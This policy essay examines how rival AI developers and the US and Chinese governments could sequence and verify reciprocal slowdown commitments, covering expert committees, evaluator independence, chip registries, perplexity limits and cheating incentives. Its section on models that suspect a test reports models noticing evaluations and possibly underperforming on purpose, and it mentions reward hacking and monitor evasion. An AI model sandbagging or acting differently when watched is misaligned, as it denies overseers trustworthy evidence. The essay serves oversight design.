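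Finland and Norway led about twenty other governments, including Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, in a more specific request for countries to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This comes close to a trigger, since a finding about capabilities would bring governments together, but it would not oblige them to act. Britain did not sign (Chatham House, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, 2026), and neither the United States nor China belongs to the group.

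In November 2025 a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the scale of AI training and check compliance by tracking AI chips and their use. A US–China executive council would let the two governments that matter most settle the order of steps and change it later. But if each government can block the other, the council would deadlock over the same questions as the governments do, unless the draft's technical staff could issue findings without the council's permission. The team acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

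Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in March 2025. It would require audits of models, information security and company governance above a certain level of computing power. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The network would both certify the risks and impose the pause, which would give it more power than any of the historical committees had. It would start with expertise, but the network of institutes that governments formed in 2024 did not include China, and its members have no general right to enter companies.

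### Would Washington and Beijing accept a common judge?

The United States and China may well not accept a neutral expert committee. When Trump rejected the idea of international guardrails in September, he wrote that AI needs only a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". China is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Hot Air argues that no Chinese company would let Western auditors into its laboratories. American companies would presumably be just as reluctant to admit Chinese auditors.

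Part of China's stated objection is that Amodei's plan would exclude it from the global system for governing AI, a complaint Alberto quotes from the state-run Global Times. A body with equal Chinese and American membership would answer that complaint, though not China's objection to export controls. Hot Air also quotes China's AI Safety Governance Framework as warning of a trend towards recursive self-improvement, so the two countries' experts would at least have a shared danger to discuss.

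A deal between the United States and China would also cover most of the problem. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Krasodomski (2026) therefore thinks, in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, that Britain's G20 plan needs the support of both countries.

The objection is strongest against a judge whose rulings are binding. The governments might more easily accept a body that only reports facts, especially about a narrow subject such as AI incidents, for which they have already agreed to set up a channel. They could also use two national teams instead of a common judge. But they cannot avoid judgement altogether, because some official in each capital will decide whether the other side has complied, probably with worse evidence.

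### Experts who depend on the companies

The people who understand frontier models best usually work or used to work for the companies that build them, or need those companies' permission to access the models. Joëlle Barral, a member of the UN panel, is an executive at Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. She serves in a personal capacity, so she does not speak for Google on the panel, but this does not remove any stake she has in the company.

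Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the UN Scientific Panel on AI has not explained how it secures its independence (*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). Ahmed (2026) reports that the panel also has close ties to donors who financed companies it has assessed (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*).

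Hot Air makes a broader accusation, that every outside auditor belongs in practice to a movement that Anthropic and its associates control. METR contradicts part of this by saying that it takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also rules out evaluators who hold shares in the company they assess. These rules cannot prevent friendships or shared beliefs, and a company that thinks Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI might reasonably worry about an evaluator that agrees with Anthropic.

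METR's dependence on access seems a more serious problem than its funding. It uses large amounts of free computing from the developers and has said that its need for good working relationships affected how it designed its pilot and which redactions it challenged. With only about five frontier laboratories in the United States, an evaluator that offends one could lose a fifth of its subjects, so it would probably be lenient towards all of them. If everyone expects a certificate to be lenient, it gives neither company in a dispute a reason to take its next step, even though the leniency favours neither.

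A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure, because a company could no longer punish an evaluator by shutting it out. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are so few laboratories, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But government evaluators would depend on ministers, who may want their own countries' companies to win. They would also not be fully independent of private evaluators, since AISI is one of METR's funders and works with it.

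Without a law, the companies could agree to pay into a common fund and give up the right to choose their own evaluator. Each company might strike a few names from a list of candidates, and a public body would appoint evaluators from the rest. Former employees could serve if they had sold their shares and were not the sole judge of their old employer. The ozone treaty also relies on experts with industry jobs, but they mostly assess technologies, so they have less opportunity to favour their employers than if they certified their employers' compliance.

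### Legitimacy without access

The UN panel has the support of more countries than any evaluator does, but it has no right to inspect a company. Giving it more access might also reduce its legitimacy. If only a handful of its members saw American companies' secrets, the others would have to trust conclusions they could not check, and governments with no national in that group would ask why they were left out.

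UN Secretary-General António Guterres has encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel. Their involvement could improve its reports, though volunteers will share only what their employers allow.

The panel and the evaluators could instead divide the work. The panel could help define what a certificate must show, and evaluators with access could do the checking. One or two panel members might accompany the evaluators as witnesses, as the two clergymen did in Northern Ireland. Without needing to understand every log file, they could confirm that the evaluators had seen what they asked to see and that nobody had edited their conclusions. The panel would need permission from its governments for this, since its current mandate is "strictly scientific, non-political", according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent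 International Scientific Panel on AI*.

### One committee, two national teams or a temporary panel

A single joint committee has the great advantage of giving one answer. If it is permanent, it can also revise the timetable and remember why the steps were put in their order. But it needs inside access to both parties, and they must agree on its members before it can start work. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably manage this, since both have already promised to admit evaluators. The US and Chinese governments would find it much harder.

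Using two national teams would require less of the governments. Each team could inspect its own country's laboratories by a shared method and give the other team enough evidence to repeat the analysis. This would keep most secrets within each country, but each team would have to trust that the other's evidence was complete. Alternatively, each team could inspect the other country's laboratories, as American and Soviet inspectors did with missiles. This would produce better evidence but expose more secrets.

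Two teams that use the same method can still reach different conclusions. Suppose that each team is honest and reaches the wrong answer about a step 5% of the time, independently of the other. They will disagree on 9.5% of the steps, and the chance of at least one disagreement in ten steps is about 63%. If each team is wrong only 1% of the time, that chance is still 18%. Political pressure would make disagreement more likely, as it probably did among the seismologists of late 1959. The teams would therefore need a rule for disagreements, such as repeating the test or asking a third expert whom both had approved beforehand.

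A small temporary committee, appointed for one dispute, is the quickest to set up. The Dawes Committee needed about three months from its first meeting, and Mitchell's group in Northern Ireland less than eight weeks. Burnham cited a similar precedent to the UN, saying that the small working groups the G20 formed during the 2008 financial crisis had worked. A temporary committee can concentrate on one bargain, and the parties risk little by appointing it because it cannot acquire new powers later. But it is badly suited to revising a timetable, as the 1958 Conference of Experts showed. AI methods change faster than seismology did, so the committee's mandate should at least say who can recall the members and on what grounds.

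For the American developers, the most practical arrangement may be a temporary committee that proposes an order for the commitments and embedded evaluators who certify each step using one agreed test. The committee could reconvene whenever an evaluator reported that the test no longer worked. For the two governments, national teams look more realistic than a joint committee. The teams could begin by testing the same publicly available model and comparing their results, so that each government could find out how often they disagree before any commitment depended on their findings.

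## What order of steps could work for AI, and could it be checked in time?

Neither the developers nor the US and Chinese governments have agreed on an order of steps. The two timetables below illustrate what a committee might propose, and their dates are invented. Both begin with steps that demand little of the parties and end with limits on training. The parties take each step in parallel, and proof that they have taken it triggers the next.

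### An illustrative timetable for OpenAI and Anthropic

In this example, a temporary committee has proposed the order, and embedded evaluators certify the steps.

| Month | What both companies do | Proof | What the proof triggers | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tell each other about serious incidents within three days | Notices match the companies' internal incident logs | Common tests | Evaluators examine the logs within a week; other work continues |
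| 1 | Let evaluators run the same tests on each company's strongest internal model | Evaluators confirm that they used the agreed method | Equal access for evaluators | Another evaluator repeats the test within ten days |
| 2 | Give evaluators the same access to staff, logs and training plans | Evaluators confirm that they saw what they asked for | Declarations of training runs | The next step waits until they get access |
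| 3 | Declare computing clusters, and large training runs before they start | Computing records match the declarations | Waiting periods | Evaluators investigate unexplained computing for up to two weeks |
| 4 | Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research | Logs show who used the model and for what | A 30-day wait after the next such model, then 60 days | The accused company keeps waiting for up to 30 more days during a second check |
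| 8 | Keep new models below an agreed limit until monitoring improves | Tests and training records | A higher limit once evaluators confirm the improvement | The limit stays for up to 60 days, after which either company may give notice to leave |

OpenAI and Anthropic have already begun something like this. OpenAI published a record of its pretraining progress on 22 November. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's record, "responding in kind", in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The companies did not need a committee for this exchange, but nobody outside them has certified the figures.

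The waiting periods would be harder to arrange because the companies finish models at different times. A company that finished a model just before month four could go most of the year without having to wait, so the committee would have to apply the rule to every model trained after an earlier date, including those already in use.

Evaluators would also need to check what a company does while it waits. Amodei has acknowledged that smaller-scale research continued during Anthropic's six-week delay and would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A certificate that pretraining had not begun would be accurate, but OpenAI could easily overestimate how much the delay had slowed Anthropic.

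The later steps carry a legal risk. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) reports that six days after Amodei's September essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to a slowdown that would restrict improvements to their products. Incident notices and common tests probably carry less risk than an agreement to wait, so the companies could start those while seeking an antitrust waiver for the rest. A committee would also have to supply the numbers and dates that OpenAI's November proposal left out.

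### An illustrative timetable for Washington and Beijing

Here each government has a national team, and the teams check each other's work.

| Month | What both governments do | Proof | What the proof triggers | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Report serious AI incidents to each other within three days | Test messages arrive; notices match incidents that later become public | Shared tests | Officials meet within a week; other work continues |
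| 1 | Test the same publicly available model by the same method | Results agree within a margin fixed beforehand | Declarations of computing sites | The teams repeat the test, then ask an expert both approved in advance |
| 3 | Declare data centres above an agreed size and the AI chips in them | Satellite images, power use and chip sales fit the declarations | Visits | The declaring government explains a gap or offers a visit within 14 days |
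| 5 | Admit the other side's inspectors to some declared sites in the same week | Inspectors count chips and install agreed monitoring | A limit on training | Both suspend further visits for up to 30 days while the teams investigate |
| 7 | Stop training runs above an agreed size for 60 days | Monitoring at declared sites; intelligence about undeclared ones | Renewal, or a higher limit if safeguards have improved | The limit stays for up to 30 more days, after which either side may give notice to leave |

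A seven-month timetable is ambitious but not absurd, since Iran went from the end of negotiations to certified compliance in six months. But the United States and China have not begun to negotiate limits on training, and the timetable gives China no relief from export controls. If China insisted on that relief, the engineers could not settle the question for the two governments.

Equal steps would also burden the two countries unequally. The United States has about five times as much capacity as China among the world's largest AI supercomputers. If each country opened three sites, China would probably expose a larger share of its industry, but if each opened a tenth of its capacity, the United States would expose far more computers. The committee would have to propose how much one country should open in return for a given step by the other.

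Visits and declarations are also less reversible than they look. If a government stops sending incident notices, its rival will still know where the government's data centres are. This is a reason to start with tests on a public model, which reveal almost nothing about either country's own models.

The limit on training is the most dangerous step for a country that complies while its rival cheats. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, so a 60-day American stop would erase about a third of that lead if China carried on at full speed. The loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies progress partly by learning from American models. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely.

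That may not reassure Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people there how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable, and none had a clear answer.

### What chips and data centres can prove

Frontier training needs large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, proposes an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Inspectors could compare the chips made at the factories with those declared at the data centres. National intelligence agencies would look for secret sites, much as they do for nuclear weapons.

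A registry shows where the chips are, but not what they are doing. Aarne and Petrie would add a separate security processor to each AI chip, inside a casing that detects tampering. The processor could produce a trustworthy record of the chip's work, or block work that the agreement bans. Each country would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the design. One solution is to fit two processors, one designed and made by each side, and lock the chip if their outputs differ.

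Inspectors would also watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they sampled one device in a thousand, their chance of finding at least one compromised device would be about 10% if there were 100 of them, 63% if there were 1,000, and 95% if there were 3,000. Sampling therefore suits a limit on training, because a secret training programme would need many compromised chips. It would do little to stop theft, since one compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

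Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could grow fairly quickly but very high assurance would take longer. A limit that began in month seven would therefore have to rely mainly on people at the sites, power records and ordinary monitoring software. Older chips without the new processors would also remain in use for years.

Limits on computing may also fail to catch capable models. According to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, far below outside estimates. A limit at that level would have missed these models, including some that advanced the frontier. A fixed limit would also allow steadily more capable models as developers learn to do more with the same chips.

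Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in several countries assumed companies would keep advancing AI by enlarging pretraining, when companies were turning to other methods. His suggestion that pretraining might be reaching its limits now looks wrong, because OpenAI's pretraining results improved sharply in 2026. But his warning about the laws still holds, because inspectors who watched only for very large pretraining runs would miss progress made in later stages of training.

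### What an inspection gives away

An inspector who sees enough to judge a company's progress may also learn things that could help a rival catch up. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR still published its main conclusions about risk.

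OpenAI would have to accept similar certificates about Anthropic without seeing the evidence behind them. That could work for a narrow question, such as whether a training run began before an agreed date. It would be harder for a question about how fast research is moving, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and OpenAI could not check whether METR had chosen the right one.

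The governments would have more reason to worry, because inspectors from the other country would report to a military rival. They could reduce the risk by agreeing exactly what information may leave a site. An inspector might count the chips and confirm that a monitoring device's seal was intact, while the device reported only whether a training run had exceeded the limit. A yes-or-no answer would reveal less than a full log, but it would also make mistakes harder for the other side to spot.

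### The dispute over perplexity

The limits in both timetables need a unit. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki argues for perplexity. A language model estimates the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The higher the probability it gives to the token that actually follows, the lower its perplexity.

OpenAI reports loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.70 to 0.68, though he does not know what they will be.

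He prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks partly because researchers have to replace benchmarks once models get nearly everything right, whereas they have used perplexity since before ChatGPT existed. He also thinks perplexity would remain useful no matter how much AI research AI systems were doing. He suggests that developers could pass the first limit after reaching a milestone such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

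The measure would also suit a committee because developers can track loss throughout pretraining, so an evaluator could see a model approaching the limit and ask the company to stop.

Kaplan replies that loss misses too much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures.

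| Model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The blogger thezvi points out that in OpenAI's data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI's models learned to reason through hard problems.

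Kaplan also expects companies to find ways around a limit on loss. They could train smaller base models and rely more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise a score instead of doing what its developers want. In Anthropic's own tests, models with more pretraining tended to score lower for misaligned behaviour. A limit on pretraining could therefore lead developers to build more dangerous models, although Kaplan concedes that the scores are hard to interpret when models can detect that they are being tested.

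He would combine an index of models' capability after training, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up research. Embedded auditors would check the results, and developers would wait before using a new model to build its successor.

His figures are a strong argument against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki suggested limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and wrote that perplexity does not capture advances outside pretraining. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give loss. Kaplan's set of measures covers more of the danger, but parts of it would be harder to certify, such as the speed-up in research, which METR had just found so hard to interpret.

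The companies' losses are not directly comparable either, as Microsoft's AI chief objected in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The companies divide text into tokens differently and use different test data. OpenAI's figures come from its private code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. An evaluator could remove some of the differences by running every company's model on the same secret text and scoring it per character. Or the committee could measure each company against its own earlier models, though a company that had recently made a big advance would start with an advantage.

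Kaplan observes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. A committee could therefore treat a very low loss as enough to trigger a pause, but evaluators would need other evidence to certify that a model with a higher loss was below the limit.

### Models that suspect a test

Tests of a finished model's behaviour have a similar weakness. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's summary of the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that considers this may not behave differently, but evaluators can no longer assume that its good behaviour would continue outside the test.

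Anthropic has acknowledged the same problem. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports the company's warning that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, either by its own choice or because people told it to. The second is worse for reciprocal commitments, because a company could tell a model to underperform to keep it officially below a limit.

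A high score is therefore better evidence than a low one, because a model can hide an ability but cannot easily fake one. Evaluators could treat a high score alone as a trigger, but require training records and evidence from everyday use before certifying that a model is below a limit. Anthropic has been making its tests more realistic by basing scenarios on real internal work, which should help, though a model may still recognise some of them as tests.

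Many of the steps in the timetables don't depend on a model's behaviour. An evaluator can check records of when a company began training, who used a model and which computers ran it. Companies can falsify these records, but several employees would probably have to know. Perplexity may also be harder for a model to manipulate, because developers can measure it before they train the model to act as an agent.

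### Would either side gain by cheating?

Aarne and Petrie offer a simple calculation of when two rivals would keep an agreement. They give cooperation a value of 1 for each side. If one side secretly breaks the agreement, the other finds out and both race. The race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability *d*. Otherwise, the side that cheated first wins with probability *p*, and winning is worth *W*. Losing is worth nothing, the same as a catastrophe. Neither side gains by cheating if

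*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

Their main example sets *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%. The agreement then holds as long as the first party to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think a good inspection system could detect cheating quickly enough to keep that chance well below 74%.

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Agreement holds if the first cheat's chance of winning is below |
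|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

The result depends heavily on *W*, the value of winning relative to cooperating. Even if inspectors caught a violation at once, two evenly matched rivals would each have about a 50% chance of winning the race that followed. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, the agreement would therefore fail if either side put *W* above about 2.2. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that *W* would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued additional territory and resources as highly as those it already had. They chose 1.5 because they think most states would value further gains less.

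Their estimate of the danger is also uncertain. It draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. But the calculation should use the risk that each government believes in. A president who called the danger a hoax would put that risk near zero, and the agreement would then depend entirely on how much he wanted to win.

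Aarne and Petrie admit that treating defeat as no better than a catastrophe makes the agreement look stronger than it is. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% in their main example would fall to about 68%.

A country that is ahead might also refuse to sign. With *W* at 1.5, a leader that expected an 80% chance of winning would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. The other side could offer concessions to make the agreement more attractive.

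Hardware that blocks forbidden training would make ordinary cheating harder, but a country that found a way around it could gain a large advantage while its rival's chips were still restricted. An agreement that relied only on inspection would leave each country free to respond if the other cheated. But it would also leave both with huge numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a race if the agreement collapsed.

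### How an agreement could end

Most people who propose limits on AI training expect to lift them eventually. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none set out conditions that would void the treaty entirely. These treaties mainly explain what a country must do to leave early.

The illustrative timetables raise the limit when safeguards improve, which Finke calls a relaxation condition. The parties could let a council of experts decide when that has happened. But governments may disagree with the experts about how cautious to be, or about how to weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI, so they may see the council's power as a loss of sovereignty. The parties could instead ask the experts to judge whether researchers have solved a list of specific technical problems. That would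 be easier to verify, but progress on the list might not make AI safe.

A fixed end date is simpler still, but developers who expect the limit to expire can spend the time preparing to race. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation, set up at the beginning, would specify the conditions for safe development. Countries could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. This postpones the hardest question, what those conditions should be, but leaves it to the organisation rather than to whoever is in office when the period ends.

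Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to catch up and begins building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so the members would have time to respond. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 agreements.

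The agreement also needs to specify what happens by default when the end date arrives. In 2025, European governments used their power to restore UN sanctions on Iran partly because it was about to expire. An AI agreement could avoid some of that pressure by extending its limit once, for perhaps 60 days, if the new organisation had not finished its work.

### Keeping up with the models

METR measures AI progress partly by time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year.

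| Period | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|
| One month | 1.2-fold |
| Three-month inquiry | 1.8-fold |
| Four months' notice | 2.2-fold |
| Seven months before the US–China training limit | 3.8-fold |
| One year | 10-fold |

Suppose a committee spent three months deciding whether models had reached a time-horizon limit. If the best model was at 60% of the limit when the inquiry began, its successors would be about 7% past it by the end. The committee's report could be correct about the model it examined but come too late to catch the newer ones before they passed the limit.

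Time horizons do not measure danger, and the trend in their growth may not last. An agreement that slowed research would also slow that growth. The problem is most serious before the limits take effect, while the parties are still working up to them through easier steps.

Short mandates would help. The Dawes Committee took about three months to write its report, and AI time horizons would now grow by more than 40% in even eight weeks. A committee on AI might have four weeks to examine one question and then have to report whatever it had found. It would make more mistakes, so its findings should lead first to measures that are easy to undo.

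The parties can save more time by agreeing beforehand which safeguards each level of capability requires, so that the experts decide only which level a model has reached. The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is quick for a treaty, but its 1990 adjustments took about eight months to come into force, long enough for AI models' time horizons to grow almost fivefold. AI limits would therefore have to change without a new vote each time.

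A default pause, such as the 60- to 90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law, would prevent further progress from overtaking an inquiry. A company that can put a new model into use when time runs out has a reason to stall, whereas one that must wait until the inspectors finish has a reason to give them what they need quickly.

Default pauses also tempt rivals to make false accusations. If China could stop American training for 90 days by raising a suspicion, it could close nearly half of an American lead of six or seven months. The rules could require the accuser to pause as well, limit the first pause to 30 days, and allow each side only a few challenges a year. With a 10% false-alarm rate, ten judgements would then delay two honest parties by about 30 days on average, which is much better than ending the agreement at the first mistaken finding.

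The governments could also take some steps at the same time. If they declared their computing sites while their teams were still testing a public model, the limit on training could begin in month five instead of month seven. Time horizons would have grown about 2.6-fold by month five, compared with 3.8-fold by month seven. But each government would have to reveal where its data centres were before it knew whether the two teams could agree on a simple test.
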